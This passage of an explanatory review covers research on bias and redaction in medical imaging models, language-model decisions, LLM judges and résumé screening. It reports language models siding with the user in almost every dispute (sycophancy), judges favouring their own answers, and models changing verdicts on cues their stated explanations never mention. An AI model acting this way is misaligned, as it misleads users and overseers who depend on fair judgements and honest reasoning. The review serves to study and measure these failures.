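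Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, argue that a model doesn't necessarily use race just because a second classifier can predict race from its features. A network that sorts coloured shapes by colour may compute features that a second classifier can use to identify the shapes, even though shape plays no part in the sorting. Only the original final layer determines which features affect the decision, and the test replaces that layer.

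They repeated the test on several networks, including one trained only on everyday photographs (from ImageNet, a standard collection) and an untrained one with random weights. The table shows the AUC for predicting race from CheXpert images.

| Frozen network | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on disease, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Trained on disease, white patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
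| Trained on everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

Race can be predicted as well from the features of the network trained on photographs as from those of the disease model, even though the photograph network cannot have learned a shortcut from race to disease. A high score for predicting race therefore shows that the features contain information about race. A model needs that information to use race, but its presence is far from enough to show that the model does.

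Glocker and colleagues propose three further checks. The first is to draw new test sets in which the racial groups have equal numbers, similar ages and the same rates of disease. On CheXpert, the unequal error rates for the label "no finding" then seemed to disappear, which suggests that differences between the patients tested had caused them. For pleural effusion, or fluid around the lungs, the model still flagged Black patients less often, whether or not they had it.

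Next, they trained a network to predict disease, sex and race together. It predicted disease about as accurately as the disease-only network, but its features predicted race much better, with an AUC about 0.17 higher. The disease-only network had therefore kept far less information about race than it could have.

Finally, Glocker and colleagues plotted the main directions in which the features varied. If the model treated race as a sign of disease, patients should separate by race along the same direction that separates the sick from the healthy. They saw no such pattern, though statistical tests showed a shift in the effusion scores of Black patients. Visual inspection can miss weak links, and they report only that they found no strong evidence that the model used race.

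Differences in how often each label occurs may explain the exception. In CheXpert, 41% of white patients' images show effusion but only 33% of Black patients' do, so a model can reduce its training errors by using clues to race. For "no finding" the rates are 8% and 10%, so those clues would help little. These rates are consistent with the model using race to predict effusion, but they don't prove that it does.

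### Redacting the reports used in training

Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, directly tested training-time redaction in image networks that learn by matching X-rays to radiologists' reports. They trained networks on the original reports, on reports with 14 race and sex terms and ages in digits removed, and on reports with an added sentence stating the patient's race, sex and age band. They then fitted disease classifiers to the networks' features and applied the same cut-off to every patient.

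Neither redaction nor the added sentence significantly changed the racial gap in false alarms in any of 52 comparisons. Within hospitals, the median gap was about 9 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the disease after redaction, 10 with the added sentence, and 9 for a network with random weights. The words in the reports evidently did not cause the gap. It is still unclear whether racial information in the images did, because even a random network passes some of it on to the classifier.

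The team also tested 117 chest X-ray models built on public networks. AUC, which measures how well a model ranks sick patients above healthy ones, did not differ significantly between racial groups for any model at either hospital that recorded race, though a difference of 0.06 would usually have gone undetected in Boston. False alarm rates differed significantly between racial groups for 107 of the models in Boston and 54 at Stanford.

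Among Boston patients under 40, the median model raised fewer false alarms for Hispanic patients than for white patients, but it also missed their disease more often. It raised false alarms on 13% of X-rays of Hispanic patients without the disease, compared with 28% for white patients, and detected the disease in 50% of X-rays of Hispanic patients who had it, compared with 70% for white patients. Hispanic patients' scores were lower overall, so the same cut-off flagged a smaller share of their X-rays whether or not they had the disease. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest examining the cut-off for each group before retraining a model, although they did not test whether changing it helps.

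### Corrected models at new hospitals

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, give the strongest evidence that it matters whether a model encodes a sensitive attribute. They trained 3,456 models on the Boston X-rays, varying the disease, the training method and the settings. Models whose features revealed more about an attribute tended to have larger gaps between groups in how often they missed disease. The correlation was 0.82 for age and the label "no finding", and 0.71 for race and pleural effusion.

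The age result is weak evidence of a shortcut. Older patients have more disease, so features that track disease well will also reveal age. The effusion result is stronger evidence because Glocker and colleagues found a persistent gap for the same disease. But it is still a correlation across models, and a training setting could affect both encoding and error rates. A better test would strengthen or weaken the encoding while holding everything else fixed, then check whether the gap changes.

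Yang and colleagues also tried to remove the gaps, either by giving more weight to smaller groups or by using an adversary to remove the attribute from the features, as in the experiments on tweets. These methods worked at the original hospital. For enlarged hearts, ordinary models had a 20-point gap in the rate of missed cases between patients over 80 and those under 40, and the corrected models closed it with similar overall accuracy. For "no finding", however, the reliability of predicted probabilities varied more across groups in models with smaller gaps.

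The models' fairness often did not transfer to other hospitals. Yang and colleagues tested them on X-rays from elsewhere, across 16 combinations of disease and attribute. Models that were more accurate in Boston were also more accurate elsewhere. But in 5 of the 16 combinations, models with smaller gaps between groups in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere, and in another 3 the relationship was weak. Using a model at a new hospital can also create a gap where there was almost none. One ordinary model trained at Stanford wrongly called sick women and sick men healthy at almost the same rate. In Boston it made that error more often for both, but the increase was much larger for women, which led to a gap of 3.2 percentage points.

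Models chosen because their features revealed least about the attribute had smaller gaps at new hospitals, on average, than models chosen for having the smallest gap in Boston. Adversarial training did best among the methods. Yang and colleagues report p-values as small as 10⁻¹¹⁷ for these findings, which 42 test settings cannot produce. They presumably counted a thousand random resamples of those settings as separate data. The direction of the result is plausible, since a model that relies less on race is less affected when the relation between race and disease changes. But the result is much less certain than the p-values imply.

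In MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, Haoran Zhang, one of the lead researchers, advises hospitals to train models on their own data when they have enough. A hospital needs to know its patients' race to check such a model for racial gaps, but only two of the six chest X-ray collections that Lotfinia and colleagues used record it.

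## Language models told to ignore a fact, compared with models that never see it

Anyone can rerun a language model or a risk score, but not a juror, on the same case with one fact removed. A language model's only information about a particular case is the prompt, the text it is given, so deleting a fact from the prompt shows what the model would have answered without it. But redacting every prompt takes work, and telling the model to ignore the fact is easier. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested whether this instruction works as well as redaction.

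### Sixty-five decisions in eight versions

Christian and Mazor used 65 descriptions of yes/no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan or award a scholarship. "Yes" always favours the person. Each description has eight versions, one for each combination of two genders and four races (Asian, Black, Hispanic and white), making 520 prompts. A redacted version of each description leaves out race and gender and calls the person "they". The model's answer to the redacted version is the blind baseline.

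The scenarios come from a 2023 data set by Tamkin and colleagues, in which a language model wrote the versions of each scenario. Christian and Mazor grouped prompts that should have differed only in race, and in 91% of the groups the prompts also differed in some other way. For example, a 60-year-old applying to join the military was described as "young", "older" or "elderly", depending on race and gender. A counterfactual test with those prompts would partly measure the differences in wording, so Christian and Mazor wrote one fixed template for each scenario and changed only the words for race and gender.

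They tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that anyone can download, and GPT-4.1, a commercial model from OpenAI. They recorded the log-odds of "yes", which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no". The table shows the average absolute difference in log-odds between each answer and the blind answer to the same scenario.

| Prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
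| No instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| "Do not discriminate" | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| What would you have decided if you didn't know? | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Redacted copy added to the conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

A distance of 1.34 can raise a 50% chance of "yes" to 79%, and a distance of 3.85 can raise it to 98%. Every instruction increased the distance. In the last row, the model first received the full scenario and a request to rewrite it without race and gender. The researchers inserted a correct redaction as if the model had written it, then asked for an answer based on the redacted text alone. GPT-4.1's answer was still almost twice as far from its blind answer as it was with no instruction.

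### Smaller group gaps, larger distances

Without the instructions, both models' answers depended systematically on race and gender. The three plain instructions did reduce most of these group differences, although both models still favoured Black people and Qwen still favoured women. After the redaction inside the conversation, no significant group difference remained.

Telling a model to ignore a fact such as gender can shrink the difference between groups while moving its answers further from the blind ones, which it gives when the prompt omits that fact. Suppose the blind log-odds of approving a loan are −2, a 12% chance of "yes". With gender in the prompt, the log-odds are −1 for a man and −3 for a woman, so the gap is 2 and each answer is 1 away from the blind one. If an instruction to ignore gender then moves both answers to +3, a 95% chance, the gap disappears, but each answer is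 now 5 away from the blind one. The model approves two people it would probably have refused if the prompt had omitted their gender.

Effects in opposite directions can also cancel out across scenarios, as they did across instruments in the French orchestras, but the average distance counts every shift. In the scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 favoured men by 0.67 with no instruction, but favoured women by 1.95 when the prompt asked what it would have decided without knowing the applicant's gender.

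The extra distance matters more for some decisions than others. As in the employer example, an equal shift for everyone leaves a ranking unchanged but can alter a yes/no decision. Log-odds also exaggerate differences at the extremes, since going from 5 to 14 raises the chance of "yes" only from 99.3% to nearly 100%. The averages therefore don't show how many answers flipped. Some probably flipped, because asking for the answer "if you didn't know" made "yes" much more likely, particularly where the blind answer was "no".

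The comparison also seems to lack a control for the added instruction. The blind baseline uses the ordinary wording, while the other prompts add an instruction, and any added sentence can shift a model's log-odds. Part of the largest distances may therefore come from the unusual phrasing of the question rather than from race or gender. Adding the same instruction to the redacted scenario would separate the two effects.

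### Sending the question to a fresh copy

Christian and Mazor then let the models get the blind answer through what they call self-calling. The model writes a prompt, sends it to a fresh copy of itself that has no access to the conversation, and reads the copy's reply before giving its own answer.

When left to decide for themselves, the models seldom used this tool well. When the prompt told them to ignore race and gender, Qwen called its copy 30% of the time and GPT-4.1 24%. When the prompt asked what they would have decided without knowing them, Qwen called its copy 8% of the time and GPT-4.1 35%. When told not to discriminate, the models made almost no calls.

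GPT-4.1's calls never stated the person's race or gender, but 33% of them still contained gendered pronouns under the first instruction and 18% under the second. For Qwen, the figures were 78% and 65%, and its calls sometimes stated race or gender outright. Some calls also left out the question, as if the copy had access to the conversation. Even under the instruction that worked best for each model, GPT-4.1 made a call without gendered pronouns only about 29% of the time, and Qwen about 7%.

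For the main test, the researchers therefore did the redaction themselves. They showed each model a conversation in which it had apparently made a correct call and received a "yes" or a "no", and measured how likely it was to repeat that answer. They then weighted the two cases by how likely the blind copy was to give each reply:

P(yes) = P(blind yes) × P(yes after blind yes) + P(blind no) × P(yes after blind no)

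Both models usually repeated the copy's answer. Under all three instructions, the result was closer to the blind baseline than the models' ordinary answers, and no difference between groups remained significant.

Much of this success follows from how bias is defined. Bias here means distance from the blind answer, so a blind model has none. A model that always repeats its copy's answer also scores zero, because the formula then reduces to P(blind yes). The experiment therefore measures how much the model defers to its copy. Someone who only wants blind answers could use the copy's reply without asking the first model.

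A score of zero also doesn't mean the decision is good. Christian and Mazor acknowledge that knowing certain facts can make a decision fairer. In the example of the insurer and the red cars, the blind price was the unfair one, so a model that matched it perfectly would have been unfair too.

The templates also make redaction unusually easy, because removing race and gender makes all eight versions of a scenario identical. A real job application would still contain proxies for race and gender after redaction, and the fresh copy would receive them too.

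### Disputes between the user and someone else

The second experiment concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. The sensitive attribute is which party in a dispute is the user. Christian and Mazor wrote 60 disputes over things like dirty dishes, overhanging trees and inheritances. Each prompt gives both parties' accounts in full, labelled "My side" and "Their side", and asks whether the model sides with "You" or "Them". Every account appears under both labels and in both positions, which makes 240 prompts.

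Changing the label on an account shifted the log-odds of siding with it by 16.1 for Qwen and 9.3 for GPT-4.1. In an evenly balanced dispute, a model with a shift of 9.3 would side with the user about 99% of the time, whichever party that was. Qwen favoured the user in all 60 disputes, while GPT-4.1 favoured the other party in a minority. One weakness of the design is that "You" always means the user. A model that produces "You" more readily than "Them" would look sycophantic even if it had no preference between the parties.

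Instructions again worked poorly. Qwen's shift stayed above 11 with every instruction. Two instructions reduced GPT-4.1's shift to between 2.5 and 6.6, but telling the model not to be sycophantic produced a shift of 5.9 against the user.

Redaction was simple here because the researchers only had to replace the two labels with random letters, as in "Person D's side" and "Person Q's side". It would be harder in an ordinary conversation, where users seldom give the opponent's full case and the way they tell the story reveals which side is theirs. When the models attempted the redaction themselves, Qwen almost never called its copy, and GPT-4.1 did so more often but tended to leave out information the copy needed. The researchers therefore supplied the blind answers again.

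GPT-4.1 followed the blind answer in 79% of cases (83% when that answer favoured the user and 76% when it didn't). For Qwen, the paper gives 85% overall, 94% when the blind answer favoured the user and 89% when it didn't. These three figures can't all describe the same cases, because an overall rate must lie between the rates for its parts. The overall figure may include prompts without an instruction, where the models followed the blind answer less often, or one of the numbers may be a mistake. Christian and Mazor don't explain the discrepancy in the January 2026 version, which appears to be the only one they have released.

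The models still favoured the user under every instruction, although much less than before. Christian and Mazor conclude that the remaining sycophancy is partly intentional, because the models had seen the blind answer and sometimes overrode it in the user's favour.

A model can defer to its copy more often when the copy favours the user, without intending to. This happens if the model simply adds its existing bias to the evidence from the copy's reply. Suppose the bias adds 4 to the log-odds of siding with the user, and the reply adds or subtracts 6. If the copy favours the user, the total is 10 and the model almost always agrees with the copy. If the copy favours the other party, the total is −2 and the model agrees with the copy 88% of the time. Self-calling does leave a record of the redacted prompt, the copy's reply and the final answer, so an auditor can see when the answer differs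 from the reply.

Blind answers can also be used to measure sycophancy during training. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) scored responses on a long list of behaviours and trained models on the responses with the best weighted total. To score sycophancy, a grader compared the model's response with blind answers, which were fresh responses to the same prompt without the user's opinion. If the substance differed, the response counted as sycophantic. The researchers then increased the penalty for sycophancy when training three small models.

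In the test, the model rated the same text once after the user said they liked it and once after the user said they disliked it. Stronger penalties substantially reduced the difference between the two ratings, even for types of text left out of the training. Gaebler and colleagues attribute part of the remaining difference to grading errors. This approach also avoids having to redact the user's opinion from each later conversation, where it may be relevant to the request.

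### Newer models

Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1 were old models by the end of 2026, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on their successors. Related experiments suggest that the best newer models are much better at not mentioning a fact, but that the fact can still affect their answers.

Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, had models play a character who could not have heard or understood something in the prompt. In one scene, two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is in the warehouse, and a companion asks the character, who speaks no Spanish, what they said. Each scene has a second version with a different hidden fact. To allow for lucky guesses, Zhang took the rate at which replies named the hidden fact in their own scene and subtracted the rate at which they named the fact from the other version.

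Eleven open-weight models used the hidden fact 67 percentage points more often than guessing would when the character could not understand the speech, and 72 points more often when the character could not hear it. Most of these models could correctly state what the character had perceived. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 stayed within 1 point of guessing, and Claude Opus 5.5 within about 5. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 26 points above guessing when the prompt listed only the languages the character spoke, but this fell to 3 when it reasoned for longer.

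Whether a model ignores a hidden fact can depend on incidental features of the prompt. Changing only the layout of the scene raised the leak score of one open-weight model, Gemma-4-31B, from 0 to 62 points. Changing four features together raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 0 to 21. As expected, removing the hidden fact from the input stopped the leak in every case where the character had no access to that fact.

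People can also pretend not to know something. In *Pretending Not to Know Reveals a Capacity for Model-Based Self-Simulation*, Mazor, Firestone and Phillips (2025) showed 1,001 adults the solution to a game of Battleship or Hangman and asked them to play as if they hadn't seen it. The pretenders needed about as many guesses as players who really hadn't seen the solution, and their peers could not tell the two groups apart.

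It is easier to check whether a model has kept a fact out of its reply than out of its judgement. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked models from the GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5 families to answer surveys as consumers who had never heard of a product. For comparison, they invented a matching product for each real one, such as "Psyllyer humb" for psyllium husk. When two of the models were asked directly, in 96 questions each, neither claimed to know the real product. But the models rated real products with a good reputation 0.32 points higher than the invented ones, on a scale from 1 to 7.

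For items with a bad reputation, the average difference was close to zero because opposite effects cancelled out. Models rated hazardous household chemicals 0.57 points below their twins and disreputable brands 0.63 points above theirs. Some of these differences may come from the names, since a real name can sound more plausible than an invented one even to someone who has never heard it, but it is hard to say how much without ratings from people. Redacting the prompt cannot remove the influence of an item's reputation either, because the knowledge is in the model and the item's name is part of the question.

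The instruction that did worst in Christian and Mazor's experiment asked models to predict their own answer to a different prompt. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) tested this ability in 18 models, including several from 2026. In one example, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both predicted that adding a misleading sentence to an arithmetic problem would not change their answers, but it changed GPT-5.5's answer in 9 of 10 trials and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all 10.

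Across nine kinds of question, the best model scored on average only 0.147 higher than a simple rule, such as always giving the most common answer. The simple rule already scores well on many questions, so the possible improvement was less than the scale's full 1 point. Still, models that predict their own behaviour this poorly are not a reliable source for what they would have said without seeing the fact. The result is also a reason to doubt that GPT-4.1 knew it was being sycophantic.

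General appeals to fairness have mixed effects on newer models. *RupeeBias* (2026), an audit of financial guidance for Indian users, added a request for a fair and unbiased response. In English, demographic bias fell for most models, most sharply from 46.8 to 34.9 on the audit's scale, but it hardly changed for DeepSeek V3.2 and rose for GLM 5.1. These figures measure differences between groups, which Christian and Mazor's instructions also reduced. The figures don't measure whether the advice moved closer to what the models would have given without the demographic details.

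### Hiding the author from a model judge

Companies and researchers increasingly use language models to grade the output of other models. The sensitive attribute is then which model wrote the text, and the main worry is self-preference, in which a judge favours its own text.

An explicit label can change which text a model prefers, even when the texts stay the same. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), two models chose between pairs of stories. When the first story was labeled as human-written and the second as written by a language model, GPT-4o chose the first 78% of the time, compared with 62% when the labels were swapped. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 83% and 61%. In another set of texts, swapping the labels changed the rate by only 4 to 6 percentage points.

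Reading a judge's explanation is a poor way to detect such effects. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that judges often changed their verdicts in response to cues about a text's source or date without mentioning the cue. Rerunning the judge without the cue is a better check because it shows whether the verdict changes. Christian and Mazor compared answers with a blind baseline for the same reason.

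Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, separated the effect of labels from the effect of writing style. Ten models each chose 20 ideas for a story from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, so the selections showed no model's own style. All ten models then graded the selections. They scored a selection about 0.4 points higher on a 7-point scale when it was labeled as their own than when it was labeled as another model's. This difference was the same whether the label was true or false, so deleting the label removes it.

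Without labels, the judges showed no self-preference on average after Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge. One analysis found this only when it excluded two judges whose ratings barely varied, with at least 81% of them on two adjacent scores. Another analysis kept all ten judges and also found no significant preference, although the judges differed widely. A simple classifier could still identify which model had made a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. As with race in the X-ray networks, information can be recoverable without affecting the decision.

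Ordinary text gives a different result. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors, then rank all eight answers without being told which model wrote each one. On average, judges placed their own answers 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. All eight favoured their own answers, including those whose answers ranked near the bottom. Better answers cannot explain the difference, because every judge ranked the same texts.

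Revealing the authors' names on the medical answers reduced self-preference by only 0.09 positions, so hiding them would have achieved almost nothing. Labels had a different effect in Chae and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because "your own selection" is unambiguous, whereas a model may not connect a name such as "gpt-5.6-sol" with itself.

The preference may survive because the judge responds to familiar wording, which acts as a proxy for authorship, or because it applies the same standards when it grades as when it writes, so its own answers suit it. If the second explanation is right, no information about authorship is leaking, and redaction has nothing to remove. But a model's standards should also lead it to prefer the story ideas it selected itself, and on average the judges did not. This suggests that wording is the cause, although choosing ideas for a story is a very different task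 from answering a doctor.

If a judge favours its own answers because of their wording, another model could rewrite all the answers in one style before the judge sees them, though this might change their content. Ansari and colleagues instead recommend panels of judges from different model families. A panel limits how much one judge's preference can affect the ranking, although each judge may still favour its own answers.

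## Language models screening anonymised résumés

Redaction left no clues to race or gender in Christian and Mazor's scenarios, but a résumé without a name can still contain them in the applicant's languages, clubs and weekend activities. Several recent studies test how much a language model can infer from these details and whether they affect who gets an interview.

### Four lines at the end of a résumé

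Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, collected 100 job descriptions in Singapore and had a language model write a nameless résumé for each one. They then made variants of each résumé that differed only in an added short section listing languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. This section had five versions for each of eight groups (Chinese, Malay, Indian and Caucasian men and women), making 40 variants per job and 4,000 in all. One version for Malay men lists English and Malay, the martial art silat, crowd control at Friday prayers, and gym workouts. One for Chinese women lists English and Mandarin, ceramics, face-painting at carnivals, and pottery.

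Tan and colleagues had 18 models, the newest from late 2025, guess each candidate's ethnicity and gender, and reported the results as F1 scores. For each group, precision is the share of résumés labelled as that group that belong to it, and recall is the share of the group's résumés that the model labels correctly. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only when both are high. The models' average F1 over the groups ranged from 0.925 to 0.997 for ethnicity and from 0.911 to 0.980 for gender. Thirty-two professionals in Singapore scored 1.00 for ethnicity and 0.96 for gender, so people can see these cues too, unlike race in an X-ray.

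The researchers also deleted the lines one at a time, in the order hobbies, volunteering, activities and languages, and tested Gemini 3 Flash at each step. The F1 for gender fell from 0.980 to 0.861, then 0.774, then 0.474. The F1 for ethnicity stayed at about 0.97 or higher until the languages were deleted, when it dropped to 0.130.

Languages alone are therefore enough to reveal ethnicity, but this doesn't show that deleting them would hide it. The researchers always removed languages last, so they never tested the model on a résumé with the other three lines but no languages. Those lines mention mosques, temple festivals and Bharatanatyam, a classical Indian dance.

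Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, ran the missing test on 620 résumés for jobs in Sydney, all listing English as the only language. Each résumé's community work, activities and interests pointed to one of five backgrounds, and nine open-weight models identified the intended one 75.7% of the time on average. They were always right with explicit cues, as expected, since the researchers wrote those cues to be recognisable. With the faintest cues, accuracy ranged from 8.6% to 69.0% across models, compared with 20% for random guessing. Deleting the languages line may be enough to hide a candidate's background from some models if the remaining cues are faint, but an employer would have to test its own model.

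### Small gaps, large deviations

Tan and colleagues then gave the models two selection tasks. In the comparison task, a model was given a variant and the original résumé, which lacked the extra section, and chose the stronger candidate or called a tie. Ties counted as half a win, so a model unaffected by the extra section would give every group a win rate of 50%. In the scoring task, a model rated each résumé from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted how often each group's résumés received the highest score for the job. A model unaffected by the extra section would give all 41 résumés for a job the same score, so every group would receive the highest score 100% of the time.

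The table gives averages over the 18 models, on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap is the difference between the best- and worst-treated groups. The deviation is how far the average over all groups lies from the indifferent result.

| Task | Model gives reasons | Gap between groups | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | No | 0.065 | 0.201 |
| Comparison | Yes | 0.072 | 0.222 |
| Scoring | No | 0.063 | 0.702 |
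| Scoring | Yes | 0.072 | 0.759 |

The gaps are 6 or 7 percentage points. The deviations are much larger, but they mostly measure something other than a preference for one group over another.

In the comparison task, a deviation of 0.201 corresponds to an average win rate of 60%. The models tended to prefer a résumé with the extra section, whichever group it pointed to. Chen and Xiao found the same preference when they forced models to choose. A section that pointed to no group beat a missing section 64.8% of the time, and sections that pointed to a group won 58.8% to 63.4% of the time. When they allowed ties, seven of the nine models declared one in at least 94% of cases. Forcing a choice had also made models appear to select minority candidates only 0.39 times as often as Anglo ones, and that difference disappeared too. Tan and colleagues allowed ties, so their results don't have this particular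 flaw.

In the scoring task, a deviation of 0.702 means a group's résumés reached the top score only about 30% of the time. A résumé can miss the top score by one point, and two résumés for the same group can get different scores. Group averages were usually within 2% of a model's overall average. The large deviation therefore shows that details with no stated relevance to the job can change a score slightly. Such small changes matter to an employer who interviews only the top scorers, but the deviation doesn't measure discrimination.

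The gap between the best and worst of the eight groups is also an imperfect measure, because chance alone would produce some gap. The order of the groups is more informative, because it was similar across models. Chinese men had an average rank of 1.32 out of 8 in the comparisons and 2.25 in the scoring. Indian men and women came last in the comparisons, with average ranks of about 6.6, and Malay women came last in the scoring. Men ranked above women in all four ethnic groups in the scoring, but only among Chinese and Caucasian candidates in the comparisons. The agreement between models is still weaker evidence than it seems, because every model read the same five versions for each group, and five others might have produced a different order.

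Asking models to explain their choice in two or three sentences did not reliably help. All four averages got slightly worse, but some models improved while others got worse. The most lopsided split was in the comparison task, where the deviation rose for 12 models and fell for 6, and chance could easily produce that split (p = 0.24).

### Stereotypes and qualifications

Tan and colleagues deliberately used stereotypes, so their results show how models react to strong cues, not how often real applicants are disadvantaged. Some of the details could also be relevant to the job. The versions for Chinese men include leading the hardware team of a robotics club, repairing electronics and building computers. One version for Malay women includes caring for younger siblings and cooking family recipes. A recruiter hiring an engineer could prefer a candidate with the first set of details without considering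 ethnicity or gender.

The researchers checked whether job fit explained these results by dividing the jobs into male-dominated, female-dominated and gender-balanced groups. Chinese candidates had the highest win rate and Caucasian candidates the second highest in all three groups, so job fit is unlikely to explain everything, but it may explain some of the pattern. Chinese men ranked first for 15 of the 18 models in the gender-balanced jobs, but for only 4 in the female-dominated jobs.

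Another check added only a languages line to the résumés. The Chinese version had the highest win rate in all four models tested. The gap between the best and worst language groups ranged from 0.8 percentage points for a small Mistral model to 13.3 for GPT-5 mini. With GPT-5 mini, a résumé that added English and Mandarin beat an otherwise identical one 89% of the time, and even one that added the least favoured languages won about 76% of the time.

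Tan and colleagues treat languages as irrelevant because none of the job descriptions required one. But about three-quarters of Singapore's residents are Chinese, and an employer could reasonably value Mandarin without requiring it. The number of languages also differs between groups, with three on every Caucasian version and two on every Indian version. The check rules out robotics clubs as the cause but doesn't show whether the models were responding to ethnicity or to a useful skill.

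### More realistic hiring prompts

Chen and Xiao found that models could infer a candidate's background without it affecting the scores they gave. Minority and Anglo candidates' scores differed by less than 0.13 points out of 100. However, most of the models shortlisted every candidate, so their shortlists could not show a difference in who gets an interview.

Telling a model to be more selective can bring out a gap in interview rates between groups. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models 111 IT résumés whose names and pronouns signalled race and gender, and told them not to discriminate. With a short prompt, interview rates hardly differed between groups. The researchers then added details such as a company's name and a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview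 rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, favouring Black over white candidates and women over men. A Mistral model's racial gap grew from 2 points to 11.

The effect was hard to predict. When GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered only yes or no, a description of Meta's culture produced racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gaps vanished when the models explained their reasoning first, and returned when the researchers also told them to be selective. Deleting the passages about diversity from Meta's text made little difference. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the name changed, but none of its explanations mentioned race or gender.

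Tan and colleagues found the opposite, since their models favoured Chinese and Caucasian men. The two studies used different groups, countries and cues, so neither result predicts what a model will do elsewhere.

Karvonen and Marks also tested anonymised résumés. They added one line saying the candidate belonged to the alumni network of either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white university in the same city (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. An employer could delete college names to prevent this, but would then lose information about the candidate's education.

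### Editing the model instead of the résumé

Karvonen and Marks tried to remove the influence by changing the model's internal representations rather than deleting anything from the résumé. They averaged these representations separately over texts about Black people and texts about white people, and treated the difference between the averages as the direction that encodes race. As the model read a résumé, they moved its representations along this direction to the midpoint between the two groups, at every layer and for every token. They did the same for gender.

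This form of decision-time redaction kept the gaps below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1. It also worked when colleges were the cue, although the researchers had computed the directions from unrelated texts that never used them that way. This is good evidence that the models had been responding to race and not to something else about those colleges. Erasing a direction can leave traces of gender or race that other methods recover, as the biography experiments showed, but here it changed the models' decisions.

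The edit barely affected general ability in two of the four models. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 points for the Mistral model, 3.7 points for Gemma-3 12B, and amounts in between for the other two.

The larger side effect was a change in how many candidates the models accepted. In the realistic setting, the edit raised Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rate from 53.5% to 67.0% and lowered the Mistral model's from 39.7% to 32.9%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't account for all of Gemma's 13.5-point rise. If white candidates were 12 points behind Black candidates and the edit closed the gap by accepting more of them, the average would rise by only 6 points. The gender gaps were generally smaller, so closing them would add less. Gemma seems to have become more lenient towards everyone, as models did under one of Christian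 and Mazor's instructions.

An employer also needs access to a model's internal representations to edit them. It has that access with an open-weight model, but not with a commercial model that it can only send prompts to.

### Résumés that a language model wrote

Many applicants now use language models to write their résumés, and the model can add signals that the applicant's history did not contain. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) paired each of 30 anonymous profiles from a German job-matching service with 40 names, evenly split between men's and women's names and between German and Turkish names. Each language model they tested wrote a German résumé for each of the 1,200 combinations. The researchers then removed the names and personal details, and replaced gendered job words with neutral forms.

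Using only the words in a résumé, a simple classifier could still often predict whether the model had been given a man's or a woman's name. Its accuracy was 82.5% for GPT-4o-mini, 87.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 67.0% for Qwen3-8B. By the formula from the employer example, these predictions explain about 42%, 57% and 12% of the variance in gender. Only the Qwen3-8B figure is as low as the one for De-Arteaga and colleagues' redacted biographies, which people wrote. Ethnicity was almost impossible to recover, with accuracies of 50.0% to 52.1% for the same three models.

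Much of the gender signal came from ordinary words for a specialist. Given a woman's name, all three models were more likely to write the neutral word *Fachkraft*. Given a man's name, GPT-4o-mini more often used *Fachmann* and Gemini more often used *Profi*. The redaction replaced *Fachmann* and its feminine form *Fachfrau* with one combined term but left *Fachkraft* unchanged, so the choice between *Fachkraft* and the combined term still revealed gender.

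Merging these synonyms would remove that clue. The classifier relied on about five to eleven words on average, which suggests that a short list of replacements could be quite effective. But the researchers had set it to use as few words as possible, and it might be able to use other words if those were removed. They also did not test whether a screening model would treat a *Fachkraft* differently from a *Fachmann*.

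The more reliable remedy is to keep the name out of the prompt, as Leininger and colleagues advise applicants to do. The profiles themselves contained no information about gender, so a model that never saw a name could not have added any. Employers who use a language model to summarise or anonymise résumés should likewise remove the name before the model starts writing, because removing it afterwards can leave behind word choices influenced by the name.

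### Real applicants

Studies of real applications are rarer, partly because résumé collections seldom record race or gender. For *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues used a public records request to obtain 801 applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. They had GPT-3.5 rate each applicant from a résumé and interview transcripts. In one version, they removed names, pronouns, titles, colleges and other obvious signs of race or gender, such as mentions of a husband or wife.

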